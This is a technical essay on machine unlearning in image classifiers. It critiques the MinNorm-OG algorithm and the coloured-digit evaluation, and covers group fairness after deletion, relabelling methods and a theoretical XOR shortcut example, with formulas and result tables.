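The exact-fit assumption holds for regression with squared error. Block and colleagues also cite classification with 0–1 loss, but that loss only counts mistakes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and nobody trains a network on it directly. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradients on the retain set are small but not zero, and they push the model toward using colour.

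The two-weight model shows how small the fine-tuning updates can be. Suppose plain gradient descent, with step size 1, starts at $(0,0)$ and trains on all four inputs equally often with two-class cross-entropy. The aligned and conflicting examples pull the colour weight in opposite directions and cancel, while the digit weight grows to 10 after about 22,000 steps. If the conflicting examples are then deleted, every fine-tuning step adds a multiple of $(3,1)$ to the weights. The model begins to follow colour when the two features conflict once the weights reach $(3.75,\,11.25)$, which takes roughly 590 million further steps. A model retrained from zero on the aligned examples follows colour after its first step.

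Other choices can speed this up considerably. Adam-family optimisers divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a tiny gradient can still produce a normal-sized first step. Block and colleagues used one of them, AdamW, for every method in their experiments. Influence unlearning divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, and with cross-entropy the two shrink together, so their ratio need not vanish. Random labelling falls outside the theorem because a confident model has a large loss on a wrong label. SCRUB's forget step starts with a zero gradient for a different reason: the model is still identical to the original, so the distance between them is at its minimum. A pass over the retain set can move the model off that point.

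The theorem therefore explains why some methods start slowly but does not predict which will fail. In the coloured-digit test, NegGrad+ and SCRUB both reached the colour rule within ten passes. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) even reports that larger models improved the results of existing unlearning methods, though the effect depended on whether the goal was privacy or removing a bias.

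### MinNorm-OG line by line

Block and colleagues designed their algorithm, MinNorm-OG, to work when the loss gradient is zero. It uses the gradient of the model's output instead. For squared error, the loss gradient on an example is the output gradient multiplied by the model's error, so it is zero when the error is zero, even if the output gradient is not. The output gradient $\nabla f(\theta,x_i)$ describes how the output on $x_i$ responds to each weight. A small change $\Delta$ to the weights at right angles to this gradient leaves that output almost unchanged.

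Ideally, the algorithm would find the simplest model that fits the retain set. It solves an easier problem around the original weights:

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta_o+\Delta)+\hat R(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to } \nabla f(\theta_o,x_i)^\top\Delta=0 \text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

The added term $\hat R$ penalises large changes, for which the approximation is unreliable. The published algorithm has ten lines:

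1. It takes the original weights, the loss, some or all of the retain set, a step size $\eta_t$, a caution setting $\lambda_t$ and a number $n_{\text{pert}}$.
2. It sets $\theta$ to the original weights.
3. It repeats the following lines for a fixed number of epochs.
4. Within each epoch, it goes through the available retained images in batches.
5. If $\lambda_t$ is infinite, it skips to line 9.
6. It computes the output gradients $g_i$ for $n_{\text{pert}}$ images in the batch.
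7. It finds the $\Delta$ that minimises $\|\theta+\Delta\|^2+\lambda_t\|\Delta\|^2$ while staying at right angles to every $g_i$.
8. It adds $\Delta$ to $\theta$.
9. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the batch's loss, to repair any damage to the fit.
10. It returns $\theta$.

Line 7 has an exact solution. The algorithm splits $\theta$ into a linear combination of the $g_i$ and a part at right angles to all of them, then removes the fraction $1/(1+\lambda_t)$ of the second part. In the two-weight model, the output gradients are the inputs themselves. With $\lambda_t=0$, one step takes $(0,1)$ to $(0.3,0.1)$. With $\lambda_t=1$, each step removes half of what is left of the second part. The first step gives $(0.15,0.55)$, which still follows the digit when digit and colour conflict, and the second step gives $(0.225,0.325)$, which follows colour.

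Block and colleagues ran a slightly different version, which takes the loss step before the shrinking step, shrinks only in some epochs, and can reserve the last few epochs for repair. Each shrinking step can also be weaker than the one before. A classifier has one score per class, so they use the gradient of the highest score.

MinNorm-OG never uses the content of the forget set. It removes whatever is not needed to preserve the model's scores on the sampled retained images, whether that came from the deleted images, other retained images or the random starting weights. In the coloured-digit test, $n_{\text{pert}}$ was 50, so each shrinking step preserved the scores of only 50 images to first order. The repair step and later batches have to restore anything needed to classify the other images.

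Block and colleagues call the overhead negligible when $n_{\text{pert}}$ is smaller than the square root of the batch size. With 50 gradients, this requires batches of more than 2,500 images.

The curve-fitting task described earlier, with 50 points on a sine curve and five false ones, tests the algorithm directly. After 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs, the median of the largest gap from the sine curve was 1.89, 1.07 and 0.84 for MinNorm-OG, and 3.38, 1.67 and 1.29 for Ridge, which is fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. MinNorm-OG had the smallest median of any method at each stage. However, this score measures distance from the sine curve, not from a network retrained on the 50 true points. Such a network could itself miss the curve between those points.

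### What the guarantees cover

For a linear model with $R$ equal to the length of the weight vector, the easier problem has the same solution as the original one. The restriction on output gradients is exact in this case because a linear model's score changes in proportion to its weights. The result holds for any starting weights that fit the data and doesn't require $\hat R$.

A linear network's output is linear in the input, with effective weights equal to the product of its layers' weight matrices. But the output is not linear in the individual weights, so the approximation can fail. Consider a network with two weights in sequence, $f=c\,a\,x$, with $c=a=1$ and one retained example, $x=1$ with label 1. Changing $c$ to 2 and $a$ to 0 satisfies the first-order condition, because the two changes cancel. But the output becomes $2\times0=0$, so the model no longer fits its only example. Block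 and colleagues give a larger example of the same failure. They also prove that the easier problem gives the exact answer for the length of the effective weights if $\hat R$ freezes every layer except the first.

They treat the length of all the network's weights as a separate case. They use the shortest effective weights $w$ to construct a solution in which each layer passes on only one number, a multiple of $w^\top x$.

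The two choices of $R$ have quite different consequences for the features. Put the colour example in a linear network whose first layer initially passes its input on unchanged and whose head is $(0,1)$. The change that Block and colleagues construct for the first choice turns the representation into

$$\phi(x)=(3c,\;0.9c+0.1d).$$

The head uses only the second number, so colour decides the output. A linear probe can still recover the digit perfectly, because ten times the second number minus three times the first is exactly $d$. Under the second choice, the network gives the same outputs, but its representation contains only a multiple of $0.9c+0.1d$, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four kinds of input correctly by digit. A model can therefore satisfy one version of the definition while keeping the core feature in full, but it can satisfy the other only by making that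 feature much harder to extract.

For a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, $R$ counts the active neurons, those with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. Block and colleagues prove that changing only the output weights can produce a network that fits the retain set with at most $n_r$ active neurons, where $n_r$ is the number of retained examples. This improves slightly on the previous general bound of $n_r+1$, but the resulting network is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. The bound is also of little use for a small network and a large dataset, since a layer of 300 neurons already meets it when thousands of images are retained.

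They then set the incoming weights of unused neurons to zero and conclude that the network "reveals no trace" of training on the larger dataset. This conclusion is too strong, because the neurons that remain active keep their original incoming weights, which the forgotten examples helped to shape. None of the theorems covers a deep nonlinear network or MinNorm-OG as Block and colleagues ran it, with sampled gradients and alternating steps.

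### Does retraining find the simplest model?

The definition describes retraining only if ordinary training finds the least complex fit. This has been proven for linear regression when gradient descent starts at zero. Each step keeps the weights a linear combination of the training inputs, and the only exact fit of that form is the one with the shortest weight vector. In the colour example, every step on the retained data is a multiple of $(3,1)$, so training ends at $(0.3,0.1)$.

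The result of training depends on the starting weights, because gradient descent never changes the part of them at right angles to the data. Training from $(0,0.5)$, for example, ends at $(0.15,0.55)$, which fits the retained examples exactly and follows the digit in every conflict. Networks start from random weights or from pre-trained weights that already contain useful features, so a retrained model may keep something that the retained data did not require.

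The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so in this example it moves both weights equally and, without weight decay, ends at $(0.25,0.25)$. Colour still has the larger effect on the output, but this is not the shortest weight vector. Block and colleagues trained their coloured-digit models with AdamW, so their result about gradient descent does not directly apply to those models.

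With cross-entropy, if a model classifies every retained example correctly, scaling up its scores lowers the loss further, so no weights minimise the loss and none meet the definition. One fix is to require each correct score to reach a fixed margin, say 1, and then take the shortest weight vector that does this. In the colour example, this again gives $(0.3,0.1)$.

It is also not obvious that the length of the weight vector is the right measure of complexity. Replace the 3 in the example with a general colour strength $s$. The shortest fitting weights are then $(s,1)/(s^2+1)$, and the score in a conflict is

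$$\frac{s^2-1}{s^2+1}\,c.$$

Colour is preferred if $s$ is above 1, the digit if $s$ is below 1, and neither if $s=1$. Dividing the colour input by 3 before training, which is a routine rescaling, would therefore remove the preference for colour without changing the information in the data. If we measure simplicity by counting nonzero weights instead, neither the pure colour model nor the pure digit model is simpler, because each has one.

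In deep networks, the length of the weights can be even less informative. Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18, rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed spread. A developer can therefore halve the weights that feed into it with almost no effect on predictions, which reduces the total length without making the function simpler.

The experiments don't settle whether training picks the simplest rule that fits the data. In the dataset of grey, red and green copies, the retrained model always predicted "grey", which is consistent with that premise, but any reasonable training would produce the same result when every label is "grey". In the coloured-digit test, ridge did not reach a pure colour rule within the epochs allowed, even though it penalises large weights directly. It may have needed more training.

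The example also weakens one reason for preferring simple models, which is that the simplest exact fit often generalises best, as Block and colleagues note. If new images have colours unrelated to the digit, the least-norm model gets only half of them right, while the original model gets them all right. The simplest fit generalises well here only if colour predicts the digit in the new images as it does in the retained ones. Deletion does not always push a model toward the shortcut, and in the mathematical example of Dolgova and colleagues it pushes the model away from it.

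### When faithful deletion harms a group

Even a model that matches retraining perfectly may not be what its owner wants. If most deletion requests come from one group, the retain set contains fewer examples of that group, and a model retrained on it may serve that group's remaining members less well. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to request deletion.

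They tested this by deleting images from one group at a time. A group combines a class with another attribute, such as blond hair with being male. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet on three datasets: CelebA, Waterbirds, and FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by age and ethnicity. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Group and share of it deleted | Original, group | Retrained, group | Retrained with reweighting, group | Original, all images | Retrained, all images |
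|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men, 50% | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| CelebA, blond men, 90% | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Waterbirds on land, 50% | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| Waterbirds on land, 90% | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 86.5 | 84.3 |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29, 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29, 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 56.0 |

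Blond men and waterbirds on land are conflicting examples, because gender or background usually points to the other class. Deleting most of them makes the shortcut more reliable in the retain set and, as expected, the retrained model's accuracy on such images falls. This is a milder form of what happens with the coloured digits. The FairFace group lost the most accuracy even though De Min and colleagues list it among the dataset's larger groups, so a large group can also lose accuracy if enough of its members ask for deletion.

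Deleting 90% of the blond men lowered accuracy on that group by almost 16 points but left overall accuracy at 95.9%. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports that the overall accuracy of ordinarily retrained models hardly changed, whether the deletions came from minority or majority subgroups, but that doesn't show whether accuracy fell for any one group.

The size of the effect also varies between studies. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) deleted data from only the privileged or only the unprivileged group and found that fairness changed little after retraining. According to De Min and colleagues, that study used simple networks and tabular data, not images.

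The remedy that De Min and colleagues propose is to retrain with different sampling. If group $g$ had $\nu_{\text{tr}}(g)$ images before the deletion and has $\nu_r(g)$ after it, they draw each remaining image with probability proportional to

$$\alpha_g=\frac{\nu_{\text{tr}}(g)}{\nu_r(g)}.$$

If half of a group is deleted, training uses each remaining member twice as often as it otherwise would. Training doesn't use the deleted images, so De Min and colleagues class this as exact unlearning. The model still depends on one fact about the forget set, the number of images deleted from each group. That number is unlikely to identify anyone in a large group, but using it means the model isn't trained on the retain set alone.

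Reweighting restored nearly all of the lost accuracy at 50% deletion on CelebA and FairFace, but much less of it on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so about six remain after 90% are deleted. De Min and colleagues suggest that the network overfits these few images. The two-weight model gives a compatible explanation, which is that once a model fits every retained example exactly, showing it some examples more often adds no new requirement. The retrained Waterbirds models classified about 99% of their retained images correctly, compared with 67% for FairFace, so reweighting had far more errors to correct on FairFace.

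An alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation (group-DRO), which puts extra weight on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. When half the images of waterbirds on land were deleted, retraining with group-DRO raised accuracy on that group to 83.1%, compared with 56.6% for the original model. On FairFace, however, it cut overall accuracy by 5.8 points and left the affected group at 57.4%. De Min and colleagues prefer reweighting because it stays closer to the original model. But the original model misclassifies well over half of the blond men in CelebA, so staying close to it is a modest aim there.

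MIU is an approximate method for developers who cannot retrain. It trains the model on the reweighted retain set while making the representations of forgotten images less informative about their group. It keeps the representations of retained images about as informative about group as before. With half the group deleted, MIU with reweighting came closest to reweighted retraining on CelebA and Waterbirds, averaged over six scores, and tied with SCRUB on FairFace. With 90% deleted on FairFace, it was further from reweighted retraining than several simpler methods.

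An unlearning method can also harm a group for reasons unrelated to retraining. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied three methods to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to suppress the category of young women. Predictions shifted to old women, apparently because CLIP represents the two groups similarly. The study did not compare the results with a retrained model, so it does not show whether deleting the examples and retraining would have caused the same shift. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* found that privacy can also be uneven in language models, with at least 20% more leakage for minority data.

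Reweighting works only if the developer knows every image's group and some images from the affected group remain. In the coloured digits of Block and colleagues, the deletion removes every red 0 and green 1, so $\nu_r(g)$ is zero for those groups and there are no images to sample more often. To get the retrained model to use shape, the developer would have to add new red 0s and green 1s from people who have not asked for deletion.

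## What accuracy on relabelled images shows

Block and colleagues call their coloured-digit test "Representation Collapse". They score it by colour-label accuracy, the share of images for which the model predicts the class that the colour indicates. In most work on shortcuts a high score would be a bad result, but here it counts as success because the goal is a model that uses only colour.

### The coloured-digit results

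The methods get 5, 8 or 10 epochs to unlearn the mismatched digits and can use only 1% or 10% of the retain set. MNIST has 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s. If Block and colleagues used all of them, 1% of the retain set is about 114 images and 10% is about 1,140.

Two of the eight methods appear here for the first time. Noisy fine-tuning adds random noise to each gradient step on the retain set, and NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is a form of gradient ascent on the forget set. The table gives the median colour-label accuracy over five trials, in percent. Where the middle three trials differ, brackets give their range.

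| | 1% of retain set, 5 epochs | 1%, 8 epochs | 1%, 10 epochs | 10%, 5 epochs | 10%, 8 epochs | 10%, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinNorm-OG | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (85–100) | 100 | 100 |
| NegGrad+ | 90 (77–97) | 100 (99–100) | 100 | 91 (82–92) | 100 | 100 |
| SCRUB | 80 (74–85) | 96 (79–97) | 100 | 76 (73–83) | 100 (99–100) | 100 |
| Ridge | 73 (53–73) | 73 (66–73) | 75 (73–82) | 73 (52–73) | 77 (70–81) | 92 (81–92) |
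| Fine-tuning | 60 (52–70) | 72 (53–74) | 76 (73–79) | 73 (52–73) | 72 (65–74) | 73 (69–80) |
| NPO | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 (50–57) | 50 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 (50–58) | 50 | 50 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Block and colleagues write that MinNorm-OG, their own algorithm, "consistently performs best". No method beats it in any column, but NegGrad+ and SCRUB match it after ten epochs. MinNorm-OG's advantage is speed, since it is the only method with a median of 100% after five epochs. Ten times as many retained images made little difference to fine-tuning, which ended at 76% with the smaller sample and 73% with the larger one.

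### What the score measures

On an aligned image, the colour label and the original label are the same. On a conflicting image they differ, and with only two classes a model that gets the original label wrong must be giving the colour label. Let $p$ be the share of conflicting images among those scored, and let $A_{\text{al}}$ and $A_{\text{con}}$ be the model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting images under their original labels. Colour-label accuracy is then

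$$C=(1-p)\,A_{\text{al}}+p\,(1-A_{\text{con}}).$$

A perfect digit classifier has $A_{\text{al}}=A_{\text{con}}=1$, so it scores $1-p$, which is 90% if one image in ten is conflicting and 50% if half are. A perfect colour classifier scores 100% for any $p$.

The meaning of the table therefore depends on $p$. Block and colleagues score copies of training images, and about 10% of the training images are conflicting. A method that changed nothing would score about 90% on a plain copy of the training set. But three methods score 50%, and Block and colleagues write that failed runs often go back to digit-based predictions. Both can be true only if about half of the scored images are conflicting, as they would be if the evaluation set contained every digit in both colours.

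Fine-tuning's scores support the same conclusion. At $p=0.1$, a model could score 73% only by misclassifying at least 19% of the aligned images, which is implausible for a model just trained further on aligned images.

A digit classifier scores 50% at $p=0.5$, but so do several other models. The table compares some possible rules, assuming equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Its last column gives each rule's answer for a blue digit, a colour the network has never seen.

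| Rule | Score at $p=0.1$ | Score at $p=0.5$ | Answer to a blue digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 90 | 50 | Correct |
| Follow the colour | 100 | 100 | Unrelated to the digit |
| Follow the digit, but reverse the answer if the colour disagrees | 100 | 100 | Correct |
| Answer 1 if the image is red or shows a 1 | 95 | 75 | Correct |
| Always give the same answer | 50 | 50 | The same for both digits |
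| Always give the wrong digit | 10 | 50 | Wrong |

Gradient ascent's 50% could therefore mean that the network has hardly changed, since the gradient is almost zero when the original model fits its data closely. It could also mean that the ascent damaged the network so badly that it now gives every image the same label. Noisy fine-tuning's result is ambiguous in the same way. Accuracy on the retained images would distinguish the two cases, because it would be near 100% if the network had hardly changed and near 50% if it gave every image the same label.

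### Runs that switch halfway

Block and colleagues describe the results as bimodal, with the classifier in each run either switching to colour or falling back on the digit, so they report medians. But most of the twelve medians for fine-tuning and ridge fall between these two outcomes. Five are exactly 73%, and another two are 72%.

A model that follows colour for only one of the two digits would produce this number. MNIST's training set has 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones. Suppose the evaluation set contains each of them in both colours, 25,330 images in all, and the model answers 1 if the image is red or shows a 1. Its answer matches the colour label on every image except the green 1s, which is 18,588 images, or 73.4%.

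So these runs may have started to classify zeros by colour while still recognising ones by shape. The match is only suggestive, because a model that misclassified slightly under half of all conflicting images at random would score the same. Separate scores for red 0s and green 1s would distinguish the two cases. If a retrained model also classified zeros by colour and ones by shape, the correct score for an unlearning method would be 73%, and 100% would be too high.

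Five trials are also very few when runs either succeed or fail. The reported range leaves out the best and worst runs, so a method can fail completely in one run and still show 100% with no spread. A method with a 20% failure rate would show at most one failure in five runs, and so get this result, about 74% of the time. If a method succeeds in 60% of runs, the median of five runs would be a failure about 32% of the time.

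### A colour rule or a learned mistake

Some methods can reach a high score much more easily than others. The forget set contains all the conflicting training images, so NegGrad+ trains directly for a high $A_{\text{al}}$ and a low $A_{\text{con}}$, the two quantities that make up the score. SCRUB pushes the network away from its original, correct answers on the same images. With two classes, any push strong enough to change an answer changes it to the colour label.

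MinNorm-OG, fine-tuning and ridge never use the forgotten images, so they cannot train the classifier to get those images wrong. MinNorm-OG's 100% is therefore better evidence of a colour rule than the same score from NegGrad+.

A method that trains on the forget set could reach a high score while the network still recognises the digit. For example, the network could memorise wrong answers for the images in the forget set. If the evaluation set contains every digit in both colours, the forgotten images make up only about a tenth of the conflicting half, so memorisation alone would give a score of about 55%. If the conflicting images all come from the forget set, memorisation alone would give 100%.

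In another version, the network learns a general reversal rule. It recognises both the digit and the colour, and changes its answer when they disagree. This rule and a colour rule give the same answer for every red or green digit, so no score on those images can distinguish them. Four further tests would help tell the two rules apart.

- **Unseen conflicting images.** An experimenter could colour digits from MNIST's test set in the opposite colours. A network that had only memorised the forget set would get their digits right. A network with a general reversal would not, so this test rules out memorisation but nothing else.
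- **A third colour.** A network that reverses its answers should still recognise a blue 0, because blue doesn't point to either class. If it uses only colour, its answer to blue digits should not depend on the digit. An unfamiliar colour can upset any network, though, so the result needs comparing with a retrained model's.
- **A digit probe.** The probe needs training images in all four combinations of digit and colour, in equal numbers. Otherwise it could use colour to predict the digit.
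- **A retrained model.** Its score would show whether 100% is the right target in the first place.

In Gao and colleagues' random-labelling run, a probe still identified the deleted aeroplanes, which shows why the probe is needed. They got the same result from a simpler test that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation.

However, zeros and ones are a poor choice for a probe because they look so different that a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets nearly all of them right. Even an untrained network's features might give a high probe score, so a high score would mean little without scores from a retrained and an untrained network for comparison. A low score would still be informative. A pair such as 4 and 9 would make the test more sensitive.

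An unlearned model should be compared with a retrained one image by image. Dolgova and Stich argue that aggregate scores are incomplete for this comparison, and the coloured digits are an extreme example. One model predicts 1 if the image is red or shows a 1, and another predicts 1 only if both are true. With equal numbers of each digit, both models score 75% at $p=0.5$, but their predictions differ on every image whose colour and digit conflict.

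Block and colleagues report none of these four tests for the coloured digits. Their results show that three methods can make a network answer as a colour classifier would, but do not establish that the representation has collapsed, despite the experiment's name.

A test with more classes would remove part of the ambiguity. Slides that Block and colleagues prepared for the NeurIPS conference in 2025 list a successor called "Feature Unlearning", in which deletion leaves a coloured version of CIFAR-10 where colour goes with the class. The slides name additional baselines such as SalUn but give no scores for this experiment. With ten classes, a wrong answer on a conflicting image need not be the colour's class, so the formula above becomes an upper limit:

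$$C\le(1-p)\,A_{\text{al}}+p\,(1-A_{\text{con}}).$$

A network that learned to give random wrong answers on conflicting images would match the colour on only one in nine of them. To score well, it would have to use the colour to choose which wrong answer to give.

### Relabelling as a way to unlearn

Developers also use new labels to train the model, as in random labelling. *MUSO* (2025) proves that this can reproduce the weights of a retrained model, and not just its outputs, for linear models with more weights than they need, if the developer gives the forgotten examples suitable labels.

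The two-weight model from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its input is $(3c,d)$, for colour $c$ and digit $d$, and the shortest weights that fit the aligned examples are $(0.3,0.1)$. These give the conflicting example $(-3,1)$ a score of $-0.8$. Suppose that a developer keeps the aligned labels, relabels this example as $-0.8$ (and its mirror image as $0.8$), and trains until the fit is exact. The weights must satisfy

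$$3a+b=1,\qquad -3a+b=-0.8,$$

and the only solution is $(0.3,0.1)$, exactly the retrained weights. If the developer uses the colour's class as the label instead, the second equation becomes $-3a+b=-1$ and the solution is $(\tfrac13,0)$, which ignores the digit completely. Both models have a colour-label accuracy of 100%, but only one matches retraining.

The label $-0.8$ came from the retrained model in this example, so a practical method has to find it some other way. Colour-label accuracy also stops being a useful test if the model is trained on colour labels, since a high score would then show only that the training worked.

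### Erasing the colour label

In their experiment with grey, red and green copies of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Block and colleagues compared the methods with a retrained model, which recognises the object but labels every image "grey". Using this model as the target requires no assumption about whether colour is easier to learn than shape, because "grey" is the only colour label left in the retain set.

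They score object recognition by accuracy on grey test images. They score colour by the squared error $(1-q)^2$, averaged over coloured inputs, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to "grey". On a red image, a model that assigns probability 1 to "red" has an error of 1, and one that assigns equal probability to all three colours has an error of about 0.44. The retrained model's error is zero.

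MinNorm-OG gave the best combinations of the two scores on both datasets. Fine-tuning, noisy fine-tuning and ridge often stayed close to the original model, which already fits the grey images, so their colour error remained large. On CIFAR-10, every method had trouble keeping its accuracy on objects.

Block and colleagues ran each method with many settings, took the median of five trials for each setting, and plotted the best trade-offs each method achieved. This is a fair way to compare what the methods can do, but it is less informative about the results a developer would get, because choosing the best setting requires the scores the experiment is meant to measure.

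A low colour error is also weak evidence about the representation, because changing the head's bias alone could produce it. An experimenter would have to compare colour probes on the unlearned and retrained models to detect leftover colour information.

### Scoring against corrected labels

When the deleted examples had wrong labels, the experimenter can also relabel them correctly and score the model on the new labels. A high score means that the model has recovered from the labelling mistake. This differs from the coloured-digit test, where the original labels were right and success means getting them wrong.

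Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, give the example of a network trained on a version of MNIST in which hundreds of crossed 7s, written with a bar through the stem, are labelled 2. They point out that a request to "unlearn" these images can mean several things, and define a different ideal model for each meaning. The ideal models are all trained from scratch and differ only in their treatment of the crossed 7s.

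| Purpose | Crossed 7s in the new training run |
|---|---|
| Standard deletion | Absent |
| Correction, true labels known | Present, with the label 7 |
| Correction, true labels unknown | Present, with training against the answer 2 |
| Privacy | Present, with an untrained network's outputs as labels |

Corrected-label accuracy is a natural measure of correction but a doubtful measure of standard deletion. Yoon and colleagues note that even when a model is retrained without any crossed 7s, its prediction for a crossed 7 is not fully determined and may change from one training epoch to the next. The model may well predict 7, because the plain 7s in the retain set have a similar shape, but the data don't require it. An unlearned model that scores higher than the retrained one may suit its owner better, but it is further from the result of deletion alone.

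A low score can also be correct. If the developer has found only a few of the mislabelled images and asks to delete those, the retain set still contains hundreds of crossed 7s labelled 2, so a retrained model may still classify crossed 7s as 2. An unlearning method that produces a model with the same behaviour meets the retraining standard, and the low score is due to the incomplete deletion request.

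Yoon and colleagues designed their method for this situation and assume that the original training data are no longer available. They train a generator to produce images that the original model classifies with confidence, including some that resemble the few known crossed 7s. They separate the lookalikes from the other generated images, relabel them according to the purpose of the request, and retrain the classifier on the result. They report that their method can outperform earlier methods that had all of the target images, even when it has only some of them.

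With ten digits, a model that stops classifying crossed 7s as 2 may still not classify them as 7. An evaluator should therefore report the shares of crossed 7s classified as 7 (the true class), as 2 (the old wrong label) and as any other digit. A method that only pushes the model away from the wrong label can leave few crossed 7s classified as 2 but also few classified as 7. A test with two classes would not reveal this failure, because every image that didn't get the wrong label would get the right one.

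The correct answer can also come from a new shortcut. If most crossed digits in the training data are labelled 2, the original model may have learned that a bar means 2. Training on the corrected labels could teach it that a bar means 7, which would give it high accuracy on those labels. Drawing a bar through some ordinary 2s and counting how many the model classifies as 7 would reveal this shortcut.

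## When retraining would drop the shortcut

Block and colleagues expect deletion to push a model trained on coloured digits toward the shortcut. In a mathematical example from Dolgova and colleagues, deletion instead pushes the model away from the shortcut, and the retrained model relies on a feature that the original never learned.

### Two features and a forget set

Each input consists of three numbers. One is the shortcut $s$, which equals the label $y$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) times a strength $c$. It gives the correct label in every example, retained or forgotten. The other two numbers have random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The product of these signs is the core feature, known as XOR ("exclusive or"), which is $+1$ if the signs agree and $-1$ if they differ. Neither sign alone predicts the product, so a linear model cannot use the core feature.

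The product equals the label in the retain set and is the opposite of the label in the forget set. The two groups also differ in scale. If the forget set is a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the product is multiplied by $\varepsilon$ in retained examples and by $1-\varepsilon$ in forgotten ones. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the data look like this:

| | Share of data | Shortcut | Product of the signs | Scale of the product |
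|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 90% | $cy$ | $y$ | 0.1 |
| Forget set | 10% | $cy$ | $-y$ | 0.9 |

The model is a small quadratic network,

$$f = as+\tfrac12(u^\top\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v^\top\tilde z)^2,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the scaled pair of signs. The shortcut weight $a$ starts at zero, and the vectors $u$ and $v$ both start at $(\delta,0)$, with $\delta$ small. In every training run that Dolgova and colleagues analyse, the squared terms cancel and the score simplifies to

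$$f=as+b\,\tilde z_1\tilde z_2,\qquad b=u_1u_2-v_1v_2.$$

So $a$ measures how much the model uses the shortcut, and $b$ measures how much it uses XOR. Training minimises two-class cross-entropy by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### Why the original model never learns XOR

While $b$ is zero, only the shortcut contributes to the score, so the model is equally confident about every example. Every example then has the same influence on the gradient apart from its scale. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the retained examples push $b$ up in proportion to $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and the forgotten ones push it down in proportion to $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. These pushes cancel for any $\varepsilon$ because both are proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. No example pushes the shortcut weight down, so it grows without limit, though more and more slowly as the model becomes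 confident.

The balance also corrects itself. If $b$ rose slightly above zero, the model would become more confident about retained examples and less confident about forgotten ones. The forgotten examples would then have larger gradients, which would push $b$ back down.

### After the deletion

Once the forget set is gone, nothing opposes XOR and both weights grow. The equations for retraining give

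$$b=\delta^2\sinh\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon a}{c}\right),$$

where $\sinh$ is a function that grows exponentially for large inputs. The difference in growth comes from the form of the network. The shortcut has a single weight, which the data push up directly. XOR depends on products of weights, and each weight in a product grows in proportion to the other. So $b$ starts far behind but eventually overtakes $a$.

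Dolgova and colleagues state the result in terms of feature strengths, measured over retained and forgotten examples together. The shortcut has strength $\lambda_s=a^2c^2$ and XOR has strength $\lambda_-=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)b^2$. Theorem 4.1 says that XOR's strength is exactly zero throughout the original training, whereas under retraining

$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_-}\to0$$

as training time goes to infinity. This holds for any forget share between zero and one half, however small.

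The representation has one other component, the sum of the two squared terms. During retraining it grows along with XOR, reaching $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times XOR's strength, or 64% of it when $\varepsilon=10\%$. The head gives this component no weight, so it can become strong without affecting predictions.

Switching features does change predictions on the forget set, where the shortcut predicts the right label and XOR predicts the wrong one. The original model classifies every example in the set correctly, and the retrained model eventually misclassifies them all.

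### Random labels stop too early

Random labelling starts from the original model, with shortcut weight $A$ and no XOR. Because the new labels are coin flips, the best score for a forgotten example is zero. The shortcut contributes $ac$ toward the true label and XOR contributes $(1-\varepsilon)b$ toward the other one, so training settles where

$$ac=(1-\varepsilon)b.$$

Putting this into the two strengths gives Theorem 4.2:

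$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_-}\to\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

| Forget share | Limit under random labels | Limit under retraining | XOR's part of the score on a retained example, relative to the shortcut's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 0 | 1/99 |

The model learns some XOR, but only enough to cancel the shortcut on the forgotten examples, where XOR's scale is large. XOR's scale is small on the retained examples, so the shortcut still provides most of the score there.

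Adding fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't change the limit. Fine-tuning makes both weights grow indefinitely, but the random labels still pull the scores of forgotten examples to zero, which fixes the ratio. The appendix proves this for any positive coefficient on the random-label loss. For random labels alone, it also proves that the ratio falls steadily toward its limit, so it never drops below 4.5 when the forget share is 10%.

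### Gradient ascent gets there slowly

Gradient ascent and random labelling without fine-tuning move the weights along the same path:

$$b=\delta^2\sinh\!\left(\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)(A-a)}{c}\right).$$

Random labelling and gradient ascent both reduce the shortcut weight and increase the XOR weight. Random labelling changes the weights quickly, because a confident model has a large loss on a wrong label, but it stops when the scores reach zero. Gradient ascent does not stop there, so it can continue until XOR dominates.

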